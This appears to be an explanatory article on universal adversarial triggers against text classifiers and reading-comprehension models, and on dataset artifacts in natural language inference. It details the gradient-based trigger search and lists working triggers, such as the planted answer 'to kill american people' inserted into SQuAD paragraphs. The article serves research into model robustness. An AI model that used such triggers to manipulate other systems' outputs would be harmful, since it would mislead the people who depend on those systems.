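# Does adversarial vulnerability in language models show that they cannot reason?

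## What a universal trigger is and what its success is taken to show

A universal adversarial trigger is a short, fixed piece of text that causes a language-processing model to make errors on most of the inputs it is added to. The best-known example comes from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019), which tested a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Putting the words "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of every positive sentence cut the classifier's accuracy on those sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%. A second trigger, "comedy comedy blutarsky", cut its accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%.

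Few people would read "zoning tapping fiennes" as an opinion about a film. Some researchers see such failures as evidence that a model does not reason, or that it does not understand cause and effect. Others attribute them to narrower causes, such as the training data or the way a network stores information. The classifier in this example was a small recurrent neural network trained on one dataset for one task, so conclusions about it do not necessarily apply to today's large general-purpose models.

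### Adversarial examples and valid triggers

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, describe adversarial examples as deceptive inputs designed to mislead a machine-learning system into a wrong prediction. Early work dealt with images, to which researchers added noise too faint for a person to see. The picture still showed the same object, so any change in the system's label had to be a mistake. In text, however, changing a single word can change a sentence's meaning and therefore the right answer, as Jia and Liang (2017) noted in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They required that a human still judge the recorded answer to be correct and that the altered example stay close to the original.

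Triggers can easily break the first requirement. Atanasova and colleagues searched for one-word triggers against a fact-checking model, which decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim. Eight of the 18 strongest triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". If an attacker puts "none" in front of a true claim, the evidence may refute the altered claim, so the model's supposed error is the correct answer. The team then made the search favour words that preserve the claim's meaning. Only one of the 18 strongest triggers was then a negation, and the attacks became much weaker. On supported claims, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.94 without a trigger. Triggers meant to turn "supports" into "refutes" lowered it to 0.06 in the first search and to 0.70 in the second.

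Wallace and colleagues guarded against the same problem by barring sentiment words from their film-review triggers. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran the attack with such words allowed. The search returned "sucks lifeless lifeless", which cut accuracy on positive sentences from 91.0% to 8.6%. That is a bigger drop, but a sentence that opens with those words is arguably negative, so the result is weak evidence about whether the classifier can ignore irrelevant text.

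A universal trigger is a single text that is used on every input, whereas an ordinary attack needs a new alteration for each one. Anyone can copy a universal trigger and use it without access to the model. Universal triggers interest researchers because the same words work in front of very different sentences, which points to a general pattern in how the model maps inputs to outputs. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the trigger produces the output the attacker wanted. When there are only two labels, this rate is 100% minus the model's accuracy on those inputs. In the film-review case, the trigger raised the share of positive sentences classified as negative from 13.8% to 70.9%.

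### How the search works

The attacker begins with a model $f$, a set of $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a target label $y^{*}$, such as "negative". The aim is to find the trigger $a$ that makes this average as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(y^{*},\, f(a; x_k)\big)$$

The semicolon means that the trigger and the input are joined into one text. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that shrinks as the model gives the target label a higher probability. The formula picks out the tokens that, averaged over all inputs, push the model most strongly towards the label the attacker wants. A token can be a word, a part of a word or a single character.

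A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion three-word triggers, too many to test. Wallace and colleagues therefore start from a dummy trigger, "the the the", and use the model's gradients to improve it one token at a time.

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, which one can picture as a point in space. The gradient tells the attacker how the loss would change if the embedding of a trigger token moved a little in any direction. A first-order approximation treats this local slope as if it continued in a straight line all the way to the embedding of some other word. The estimated effect of replacing the current token, with embedding $\mathbf{e}_i$, by a candidate with embedding $\mathbf{e}'_i$ is then

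$$(\mathbf{e}'_i-\mathbf{e}_i)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i}\mathcal{L}$$

The score for a swap is the step from the old word to the new one multiplied by the slope in that direction. The more negative the score, the more the swap should help the attacker. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes less computation than running the model once.

The straight line only estimates the loss, which curves between one word and the next. The search therefore takes a shortlist (20 candidates per position in the sentiment attack), runs the model with each candidate on a batch of sentences, and keeps the one with the lowest actual loss. It repeats this with new batches until the trigger stops changing. Wallace and colleagues measured the 29.1% accuracy on sentences they had not used in the search. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more, with one word bringing it down to 46% on positive sentences and ten words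 to 13%.

Using gradients requires access to the model's internals. The finished trigger often works on other models too, including some with a different architecture.

### A search for the worst case

The reviews in this experiment are ordinary, but the three words in front of them are the most damaging the search could find. The 29.1% is therefore not an estimate of how often a stray phrase would mislead the classifier.

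Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, tested both a trigger from the gradient search and random word sequences on their own film-review classifier, which had 89.0% accuracy on positive sentences. The three-word trigger from the search reduced this to 18.9%, while the most harmful of 256 random sequences reduced it to 49.2%. A typical random sequence must do less harm than that.

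Selecting the worst case also lowers people's scores. Jia and Liang asked human readers questions about paragraphs that contained a misleading extra sentence. Human accuracy fell by 13.1 points when each question was scored on the worst of up to five altered versions, and by 3.4 points when it was scored on a single altered version chosen at random. People make occasional mistakes, and keeping the worst of several attempts makes those mistakes more likely to count.

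The classifier might fail simply because the trigger is gibberish, so Song and colleagues tested more natural phrases. They used a text generator, trained on ordinary English, that turns a random list of numbers into a phrase, and they searched over the numbers instead of over words. They kept the numbers close to their starting point so that the output stayed readable. Then they ranked 256 candidate phrases by how much each one harmed the classifier's performance and how probable it was under the language model GPT-2.

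The resulting triggers look more like English, though not always like good English. "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" reduced accuracy on positive sentences from 89.0% to 27.0%, and "combined energy efficiency" reduced accuracy on negative ones from 82.6% to 20.0%. At the same lengths, triggers from the older word-by-word method reduced accuracy somewhat further, to 15.5% and 9.1%. Human raters judging individual texts called 44% of those with the new triggers natural, compared with 23% for the older method and 83% for unaltered text.

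It is less clear whether these phrases are irrelevant. "Accident" sounds gloomy. Song and colleagues also barred a list of sentiment words, but the word-by-word search still produced "vividly riveting soar" as a trigger for positive labels, which most readers would recognise as praise.

### The tasks

Much of the evidence on triggers comes from three tasks.

- **Sentiment analysis** asks whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion. The film-review sentences belong to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard dataset for this task.
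- **Natural language inference (NLI)** gives the model two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep" and is neutral towards "The man is famous". The Stanford dataset for the task, SNLI, has about 550,000 training pairs, and one added word can ruin a model's accuracy on it.
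- **Extractive question answering** gives the model a paragraph and a question, and the answer has to be a stretch of words copied from the paragraph. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, SQuAD, contains 107,785 such questions about Wikipedia articles.

### Competence, performance and causal questions

All the figures so far measure what psychologists and linguists call performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats on a test can perform well without being competent, and a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf call something like the panic an "auxiliary factor", because it lowers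 performance but lies outside the ability being tested. Concluding that a model does not reason because its accuracy drops therefore means inferring its competence from its performance.

Claims about cause and effect need a further distinction. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a framework that separates observational, interventional and counterfactual questions, and *Vernier* (2026), a study of causal reasoning in language models, adopts it. A medical example shows how the questions differ:

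- **Association:** Among patients who take a drug, how many recover? Records of past patients can answer this, but the answer may mislead if healthier people are more likely to take the drug.
- **Intervention:** If doctors gave the drug to everyone, how many would recover? This asks what follows from setting a variable, whatever would normally have determined it.
- **Counterfactual:** This patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? Nobody can observe the answer, because she did take the drug.

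Causal competence is the ability to work out what follows from an intervention, and counterfactual competence is the ability to work out what would have happened had some fact been different. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) divides counterfactual competence into recognising that a question describes a changed world and inferring what happens in that world. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the hypothetical scenario to distinguish counterfactual reasoning from other causal tasks. A classifier that has learned only which words tend to accompany which labels relies on association alone.

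### The disputed inference

The argument from triggers to a lack of reasoning has a simple form:

1. The trigger is irrelevant to the correct answer.
2. A system that reasons about the task would ignore irrelevant text.
3. The model does not ignore the trigger, because its answer changes.
4. Therefore the model does not reason about the task.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute a premise or the meaning of "reason". A stronger version of the argument concludes that the model lacks causal or counterfactual competence. This version also needs the premise that ignoring the trigger requires such competence, because nobody has tested the film-review classifier on interventional or counterfactual questions.

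Versions of this argument predate universal triggers. Jia and Liang thought it unlikely that the question-answering systems of 2017 had true understanding and reasoning, and designed their misleading sentences to test whether the systems had learned much beyond superficial cues. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument about large language models. When they added a clause to school mathematics problems that looked relevant but had no bearing on the solution, accuracy fell by up to 65%. Scores also fell when they changed the names and numbers in the problems. They hypothesized that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, draws the more limited conclusion, from a wider set of adversarial tests, that language models lack robust competence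 in many language and reasoning tasks.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) have since challenged part of this evidence in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They retested 20 of the models on the problems with changed names and numbers, and found a statistically significant change in performance in only eight. They did not test the problems with irrelevant clauses.

The success of newer models has not ended the argument. An OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, yet Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found researchers still divided over what such models are doing. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model reasons as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects "approximate retrieval" from training data, which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern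 matching. Both accept that the models produce correct and important results but disagree about the process, which is also what the argument from triggers is about.

Several other explanations could account for a trigger's success:

- **Dataset bias:** the way people collected the training data left a correlation between simple features, such as single words, and the labels, and the trigger exploits it.
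- **Heuristics:** the model has learned a rule that usually works on its training distribution but ignores information the task depends on.
- **Feature interference:** the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so they overlap, and the trigger disturbs features that matter for the answer.
- **Distraction:** the model can solve the problem, but the added text draws its processing away from the relevant parts.

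## One-word triggers and biased data in natural language inference

The clearest example of dataset bias is in natural language inference (NLI). Wallace and colleagues attacked models trained on the SNLI dataset by adding a single word to the start of the hypothesis. For two of the three labels, this brought at least one model's accuracy close to zero. Many of the words that worked were already strong clues to a label in the training data.

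### One word in front of the hypothesis

The team attacked two models, averaging their gradients during the search so that the final word would harm both. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise with words in the hypothesis and ignores word order. The Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM) reads each sentence in order. The team held back a third model, DA-ELMo, from the search. It shares DA's design but represents a word differently depending on its context.

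The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on test pairs with each correct label.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no trigger) | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | (no trigger) | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
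| Contradiction | (no trigger) | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |
| Contradiction | inspiring | 78.00 | 65.83 | 70.56 |

The DA model labels 99.43% of entailment pairs as contradictions when "nobody" is added to the start of the hypothesis. The held-out model fails almost as often, so the weakness is not specific to one network.

Like the negations in the fact-checking attack, though, "nobody" may change the correct label. "Nobody a man is making music" is ungrammatical, but a reader trying to make sense of it might take it as a denial. "Championship" is not a negation, and adding it makes the DA model label 98.4% of entailment pairs neutral. But one could argue that mentioning a championship adds something to the hypothesis that the premise doesn't settle, so neutral could be the correct label.

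### Why contradictions hold up better

Accuracy on contradiction pairs falls much less. Averaged over the five strongest words, the drop is 8 points for ESIM, 18 for DA and 19 for DA-ELMo. The pairs that change label move to neutral. With "joyously" in front, DA labels 29.04% of contradiction pairs as neutral and 0.03% as entailment.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models treat word overlap as a sign of entailment, so that they are more likely to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis shares more words with the premise. A universal trigger cannot be chosen to match a particular premise, and it usually lowers the overlap.

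The SNLI data favor this heuristic. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting hypotheses.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for the heuristic directly. They built a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS, in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In half of the pairs the premise entails the hypothesis, and in the other half it does not. They tested three versions of the heuristic:

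- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

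A model that follows the heuristic will answer "entailment" every time. McCoy and colleagues trained DA and ESIM on MultiNLI, a later dataset that covers more genres of text than SNLI, and both models nearly did this. They scored at least 97% on the pairs with entailment and at most 3% on the pairs without it, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, then one of the best models available, scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three types of pair without entailment.

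The test's difficulty is reasonable, since crowd workers scored 76% on a sample and linguists scored 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so the overlap heuristic probably does not explain their mistakes.

MultiNLI's training data did little to discourage the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as when "I don't care" is followed by "I care". A model can classify these pairs correctly with another crude rule, that negation in the premise means contradiction, and keep the overlap heuristic.

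BERT's results suggest that the data mattered more than the model's capacity. Earlier work had found that BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a sentence's subject from its object. Yet BERT got 0% on pairs that swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". It most likely had the grammatical information, but training on MultiNLI did not teach it to use that information for inference. Most of the failures disappeared when McCoy and colleagues added the missing kinds of pairs to the training data. Architecture also mattered somewhat, since a model that receives each sentence's grammatical structure as input did somewhat better than DA and ESIM after the same training.

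Overlap explains why no fixed word turns contradictions into entailments, but it does not explain why adding a word makes so few contradictions neutral, while "championship" makes almost every entailment neutral. Contradicting hypotheses may contain strong clues of their own, which an added word does not remove.

### Clues from the people who wrote the data

To build SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked for three new sentences: one that is definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that is definitely not true. Someone who has to write many such sentences soon finds quick ways to do it. Gururangan and colleagues identified several from the words that workers chose:

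- **Entailment:** make the caption vaguer, for example by writing "animal" for "dog" or "some" for an exact number.
- **Neutral:** add a detail that the caption does not settle, such as a purpose, or an adjective like "tall" or "sad".
- **Contradiction:** negate something, or describe an activity that rules out the one in the caption. Sleeping rules out most of them.

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral sentence said puppies were running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had the pets sitting on a couch. "Animal" and "outdoors" later turned out to be among the strongest clues to entailment.

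Gururangan and colleagues measured how well these habits predict the labels by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which researchers call a hypothesis-only baseline. Without the premises, the classifier could not do the task, but it still labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

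To find the words responsible, the team used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label})=\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}$$

The PMI is zero when the word carries no information about the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) gives counts for about a third of SNLI's training data. "Nobody" occurs 592 times there, and 93% of those hypotheses are contradictions. Since contradictions make up a third of the data, the PMI is log(0.93/0.33), or about 1.03. The highest possible value with three equally common labels is log 3, about 1.10. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count, which keeps very rare words from reaching the top of the list.

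Wallace and colleagues then looked up their triggers in this ranking. "Nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in SNLI. All ten contradiction triggers they list rank above 97% of the vocabulary. The match is looser for the other labels. Eight of the ten neutral triggers rank above 98% of the vocabulary, but "adoptive" ranks above only 27%.

They also ran the comparison the other way round. They took high-ranking contradiction words straight from the data, with no gradient search, and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. The DA model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". "Tv" does not deny anything, so the objection to "nobody" does not apply to it. An attacker could have found these words by counting, without ever having access to a model. (Similar counts explain much less about the triggers for SQuAD.)

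### How a writer's habit becomes a correlation

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) analysed how such habits affect a dataset. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as one word, helps predict the label. If there are two labels, each should apply to half of the examples that contain any given word. Only combinations of words are informative, and they argue that all language understanding fits this definition.

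They represent a writer's bias as rejection sampling. The writer thinks of an example at random. If it contains a certain word $x$ and has label 0, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and thinks of another. Examples with the word and label 1 always stay. Before any discarding, each label accounts for half of the examples that contain the word. Afterwards, the label-1 half is intact and the label-0 half has shrunk by a factor of $1-r$, so

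$$p(y=1\mid x)=\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With no bias, $r=0$ and the result is 0.5. If the writer discards half of the label-0 examples, $r=0.5$ and the result is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the writer discards all of them, the word determines the label. Gardner and colleagues use the model as a rough description of the outcome and do not claim that people write this way.

A z-test shows whether a correlation is too strong to be chance. It compares the observed share $\hat p$ of examples with the label to the share $p_0$ expected without bias, given $n$ examples that contain the word:

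$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

For a word with $r=0.5$ that occurs in 100 examples, we expect $\hat p=0.67$. The numerator is 0.167 and the denominator is 0.05, so z is about 3.3. If we tested only one word, chance would produce such a value less than once in 2,000 times. But SNLI has 28,000 different words, so some will reach it by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a stricter threshold, a z of about 5. The word in this example would pass it after about 220 occurrences.

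Collecting more data in the same way does not reduce the bias. With 10,000 examples the expected share is still 0.67, but z rises to 33, which makes the bias easier to detect, both for a researcher and for a model in training. Even a very slight bias becomes detectable with enough data. If $r$ is 0.02, the share is 0.505, and z is only 0.1 with 100 examples but 10 with a million.

Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, because the biases then tend to cancel out, but it does not help with habits they share, such as those that come from reading the same sample sentences about dogs.

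When Gardner and colleagues applied the z-test to SNLI, they found far more biased words than PMI rankings had suggested. PMI gives high ranks to words that nearly always appear with one label. The z-test also detects common words with a slight bias toward one label, such as "for" and "to" (neutral) or "there" and "near" (entailment).

They then checked whether models pick up these weaker correlations. They gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then the reverse, and averaged the two probabilities it gave each label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The average probability was higher for the first group by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. A model trained on a much smaller dataset, RTE, showed a difference of only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are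 very unnatural, as the authors acknowledge, so the test may not show how a model treats the same words inside a sentence.

### Are all such correlations spurious?

One objection is that some words ought to predict a label. A film review that contains "amazing" is probably positive, and a reader would not be wrong to use that fact. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful for classifying reviews. But they argue that it reflects how often people use "amazing" sincerely, and that a test of language understanding should not reward a system for learning that.

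Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this treats two different situations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will go with positive reviews. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentence positive, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. Both words are informative, meaning that they help to predict the label, but the label is invariant only to the change of "pizza".

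A word can predict the label even if changing it would not change the label, and the reverse is also possible. In Eisenstein's toy model, reviewers might praise pizza three times out of four and criticise sushi just as often. The food then predicts the sentiment, but replacing one food with the other doesn't change it. Suppose instead that positive reviews say "was great" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, while negative ones say "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" equally often. No single word then predicts the sentiment, but swapping "was" with "wasn't", or "great" with "disappointing", reverses it.

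Eisenstein concludes that a correlation is worth removing when a feature predicts the label but changing the feature would not change the label. Counting words cannot identify these correlations, because deciding which changes should matter requires knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes the related argument that, in language tasks, the correct label often does depend on features that researchers call spurious.

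Negation in NLI is a difficult case by this standard. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes the correct label, so a good model has to pay attention to it. Eisenstein points out that neither informativeness nor invariance singles out negation as a problem. The definition of the task gives a better argument against relying on "not" alone. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so "not" should count for or against it only in light of the premise, which a model ignores if it answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not".

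There is also evidence that this correlation comes from how the data were collected. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation is correlated with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text people produce under more natural conditions.

### Why the baseline is better evidence than the trigger

The hypothesis-only baseline is stronger evidence than the SNLI triggers that the data rewarded a shortcut. It uses ordinary test pairs, so there is no added word that might have changed the right answer, and it involves no search for the worst case. A trigger could also succeed for other reasons, such as interference inside the network. The baseline measures the data, regardless of which model someone later trains on them.

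The baseline cannot show that a particular model takes the shortcut, so Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had not. DA scored 92.4% on the easy pairs and 69.4% on the hard ones, while ESIM scored 92.6% and 71.3%. These gaps, together with the success of "no" and "tv" as triggers, make it very likely that both models relied on the clues.

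The scores on the hard pairs are also evidence that the models made some use of the premise. Both models were right on about 70% of the pairs where the simple classifier had failed, so they were doing more than matching single words to labels, although some of their success may come from the overlap heuristic. Adding "nobody" reduces accuracy on entailment pairs to almost nothing, and that figure alone would suggest that the models ignored the premise entirely.

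The case therefore shows only that these models learned rules that worked on their training data, and that some of those rules ignore information the task depends on. The same architectures might have learned better rules from better data.

### The same biases in current models

DA and ESIM date from 2016 and 2017 and are now obsolete, but the biases in the data remain. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top clues to contradiction for a hypothesis-only model on SNLI.

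Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem either. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same type of classifier on SNLI. The models also used shortcuts. For example, GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by saying that the people in it were swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set made from its hypotheses.

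A model does not necessarily use a correlation in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this by editing a suspicious feature out of MultiNLI examples while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measuring whether the model's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten features tested, and RoBERTa, a model of similar design, relied on six. RoBERTa did not rely on the clues for contradiction that BERT used, even though both had trained on the same data.

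The most direct evidence about today's large language models comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which removed words from NLI examples and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. For example, if guessing gives 33%, a model that scores 90% on intact examples and 61.5% on the damaged ones has kept half of its above-chance accuracy. The paper tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, along with older models trained specifically for NLI.

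A person would be unable to label many of the examples without their nouns. Yet every system that answers without first reasoning in text kept 36% to 72% of its above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI. On Adversarial NLI (ANLI), the same systems kept only 14% to 29%. The people who wrote ANLI's hypotheses had to fool strong models, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on it. Larger models did not differ much from smaller ones. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both datasets (43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI), but that is one model tested on 400 examples per dataset.

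Memorisation is another possible explanation, because MultiNLI is old and its examples may be in the models' training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore made new examples from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They had two other language models write hypotheses for this text, some in MultiNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known clues. Volunteers checked the labels. A negation word appears in 39% of the contradictions in MultiNLI's style and in none of those written to avoid the clues.

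All eight models showed the pattern that shortcuts would produce. Without nouns, they kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the examples in MultiNLI's style and 37% to 57% on those without the clues. With only nouns and verbs, which leaves out words such as "not" and "no", the advantage reversed in all seven models tested this way. They kept 42% to 59% on the examples in MultiNLI's style and 62% to 74% on the rest. The new set is small, and the two groups differ in other ways (the hypotheses without clues are longer), but the reversal would be hard to explain by length alone.

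Some newer datasets seem to contain fewer clues. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures, two current models with 27 billion parameters scored between 21% and 29% when they saw only the hypothesis, below the 33% expected from guessing. They scored 77% to 88% when they also saw the premise. This is encouraging, but a classifier trained on the dataset's hypotheses might still find patterns that these general models miss.

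None of these experiments on current models used a trigger, so they measure reliance on clues, not vulnerability to attack. They are still relevant to whether models that rely on clues lack the ability to draw inferences. On the intact new examples without MultiNLI's usual clues, all eight of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's models chose the correct label 93% to 98% of the time. The same models that benefit from a shortcut when damaged text gives them little other information can usually draw the inference from the full text.

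## Planted answers in reading comprehension

The triggers for NLI models pushed them towards one of three labels. A model trained on SQuAD instead copies its answer from the paragraph, so an attacker can plant an answer there. Wallace and colleagues chose an answer in advance and added it to every paragraph inside a string of about ten tokens. The models often returned the planted answer, whatever the paragraph was about.

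For example, one question was why Nikola Tesla walked eight to ten miles a day, and the answer in the paragraph was exercise. When the team added "why how because to kill american people" to the paragraph, the model's answer changed from "exercise" to "to kill american people". The same string produced the same answer to a question about why fewer students were applying to a university.

### How the attack works

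The attacked model, a recurrent network from 2016 called BiDAF, gives each position in the paragraph a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end. If the planted answer runs from position $s$ to position $e$, the attacker wants to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p_{\text{start}}(s)-\log p_{\text{end}}(e)$$

Each trigger contains a fixed planted answer, and a gradient search chooses the tokens around it. The same trigger has to work for every question of one type. The planted answers were "to kill american people" for "why" questions, "donald trump" for "who", "january 2014" for "when" and "new york" for "where". The search used 2,000 examples held back from the training data, and success was measured on SQuAD's development set. An attack succeeded only if the model returned exactly the planted words.

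They also tried the triggers on three models that they had not used in the search. QANet uses convolutions and attention instead of recurrence. The other two are versions of BiDAF. One uses ELMo, which takes a word's context into account, and the other ("Char") reads individual characters as well as whole words. The table gives success rates in per cent. The "answer alone" column shows the rates for BiDAF when the team planted the answer in its paragraphs with no other tokens.

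| Question | Number of questions | Answer alone (BiDAF) | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo | Char |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 0.6 | 31.6 | 14.2 | 49.7 | 20.6 |
| Who | 1,109 | 13.8 | 48.3 | 21.9 | 4.2 | 15.4 |
| When | 713 | 28.6 | 44.0 | 20.8 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| Where | 478 | 16.9 | 46.7 | 9.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The triggers transfer unevenly to other models. The ELMo model is the most accurate of the four on ordinary questions, but the "why" trigger fools it more often than it fools BiDAF. The "who" trigger hardly works on it. Most triggers transferred better when the search targeted two copies of BiDAF at once, each trained from a different random starting point. The "where" trigger's success rate on ELMo, for example, rose from 5.9% to 30.7%.

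In the paper's best-known result, the ELMo model answered 72% of "why" questions with "to kill american people", but this was with a shortened trigger. The full trigger was "why how ; known because : to kill american people ." Deleting any token made it less effective on BiDAF. On ELMo, deleting "known" and some of the punctuation raised its success from 49.7% to 72.9%. Those tokens apparently worked because of quirks of BiDAF that the ELMo model doesn't share. The team found the shorter version by querying the ELMo model as they deleted tokens, so the 72.9% is not a pure test of transfer.

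### What the triggers exploit

Wallace and colleagues first checked whether the SQuAD triggers, like those for SNLI, consist of words associated with the target in the training data. They took the four words on each side of every correct answer and measured how strongly each word was associated with the question type. Among the words before answers to "why" questions, "because" had the strongest association. But "how", which is also in the trigger, never appeared among them.

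They then built triggers without a gradient search, by picking words at random from the ten with the strongest association. They made 20 triggers for each question type and kept the best. On BiDAF, the results were 0% for "why", 25.5% for "who", 29.1% for "when" and 19.9% for "where". Except for "who", these triggers did about as well as the planted answer alone. In the SNLI experiment, by contrast, words taken straight from the ranking had worked almost as well as the triggers found by search.

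This shows that not every handful of associated words works. The associations may still matter, since 20 random attempts can easily miss a good arrangement. On the Char model, the best "who" trigger made this way succeeded 32.5% of the time, about twice as often as the trigger found by searching against a single BiDAF model.

The search might also have found words that work only with one particular answer, so the team changed the planted answer and left the rest of the trigger alone. With "bomb in the classroom" in place of "to kill american people", success on "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 44.5%. It rose slightly for "when" (to 45.3%) and "where" (to 49.2%), and fell for "who" (to 40.8%). "Bomb in the classroom" isn't a reason for anything, so the model seems to treat it as one because of the surrounding words.

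The strongest evidence came from cutting every question down to its question word, such as "when?". The triggers then succeeded on BiDAF 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% for "why". These are hardly mistakes, since "when?" alone has no correct answer. However, a paragraph may contain several dates, and the model returned the planted one every time. The trigger evidently looks like a very good match for the type of answer the question word calls for.

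With full questions, the same triggers succeeded only 31.6% to 48.3% of the time. The other words in the question usually kept the triggers from working, so BiDAF was not simply ignoring those words.

Finally, the team shuffled the tokens around the planted answer ten times and, separately, moved the trigger to the end of the paragraph. They used the triggers found with two copies of BiDAF. The table again gives success rates on BiDAF in per cent.

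| Question | Original | Shuffled, average | Shuffled, best | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 31.6 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 37.4 |
| Who | 34.4 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 13.5 |
| When | 39.4 | 21.2 | 38.0 | 13.9 |
| Where | 42.9 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 31.6 |

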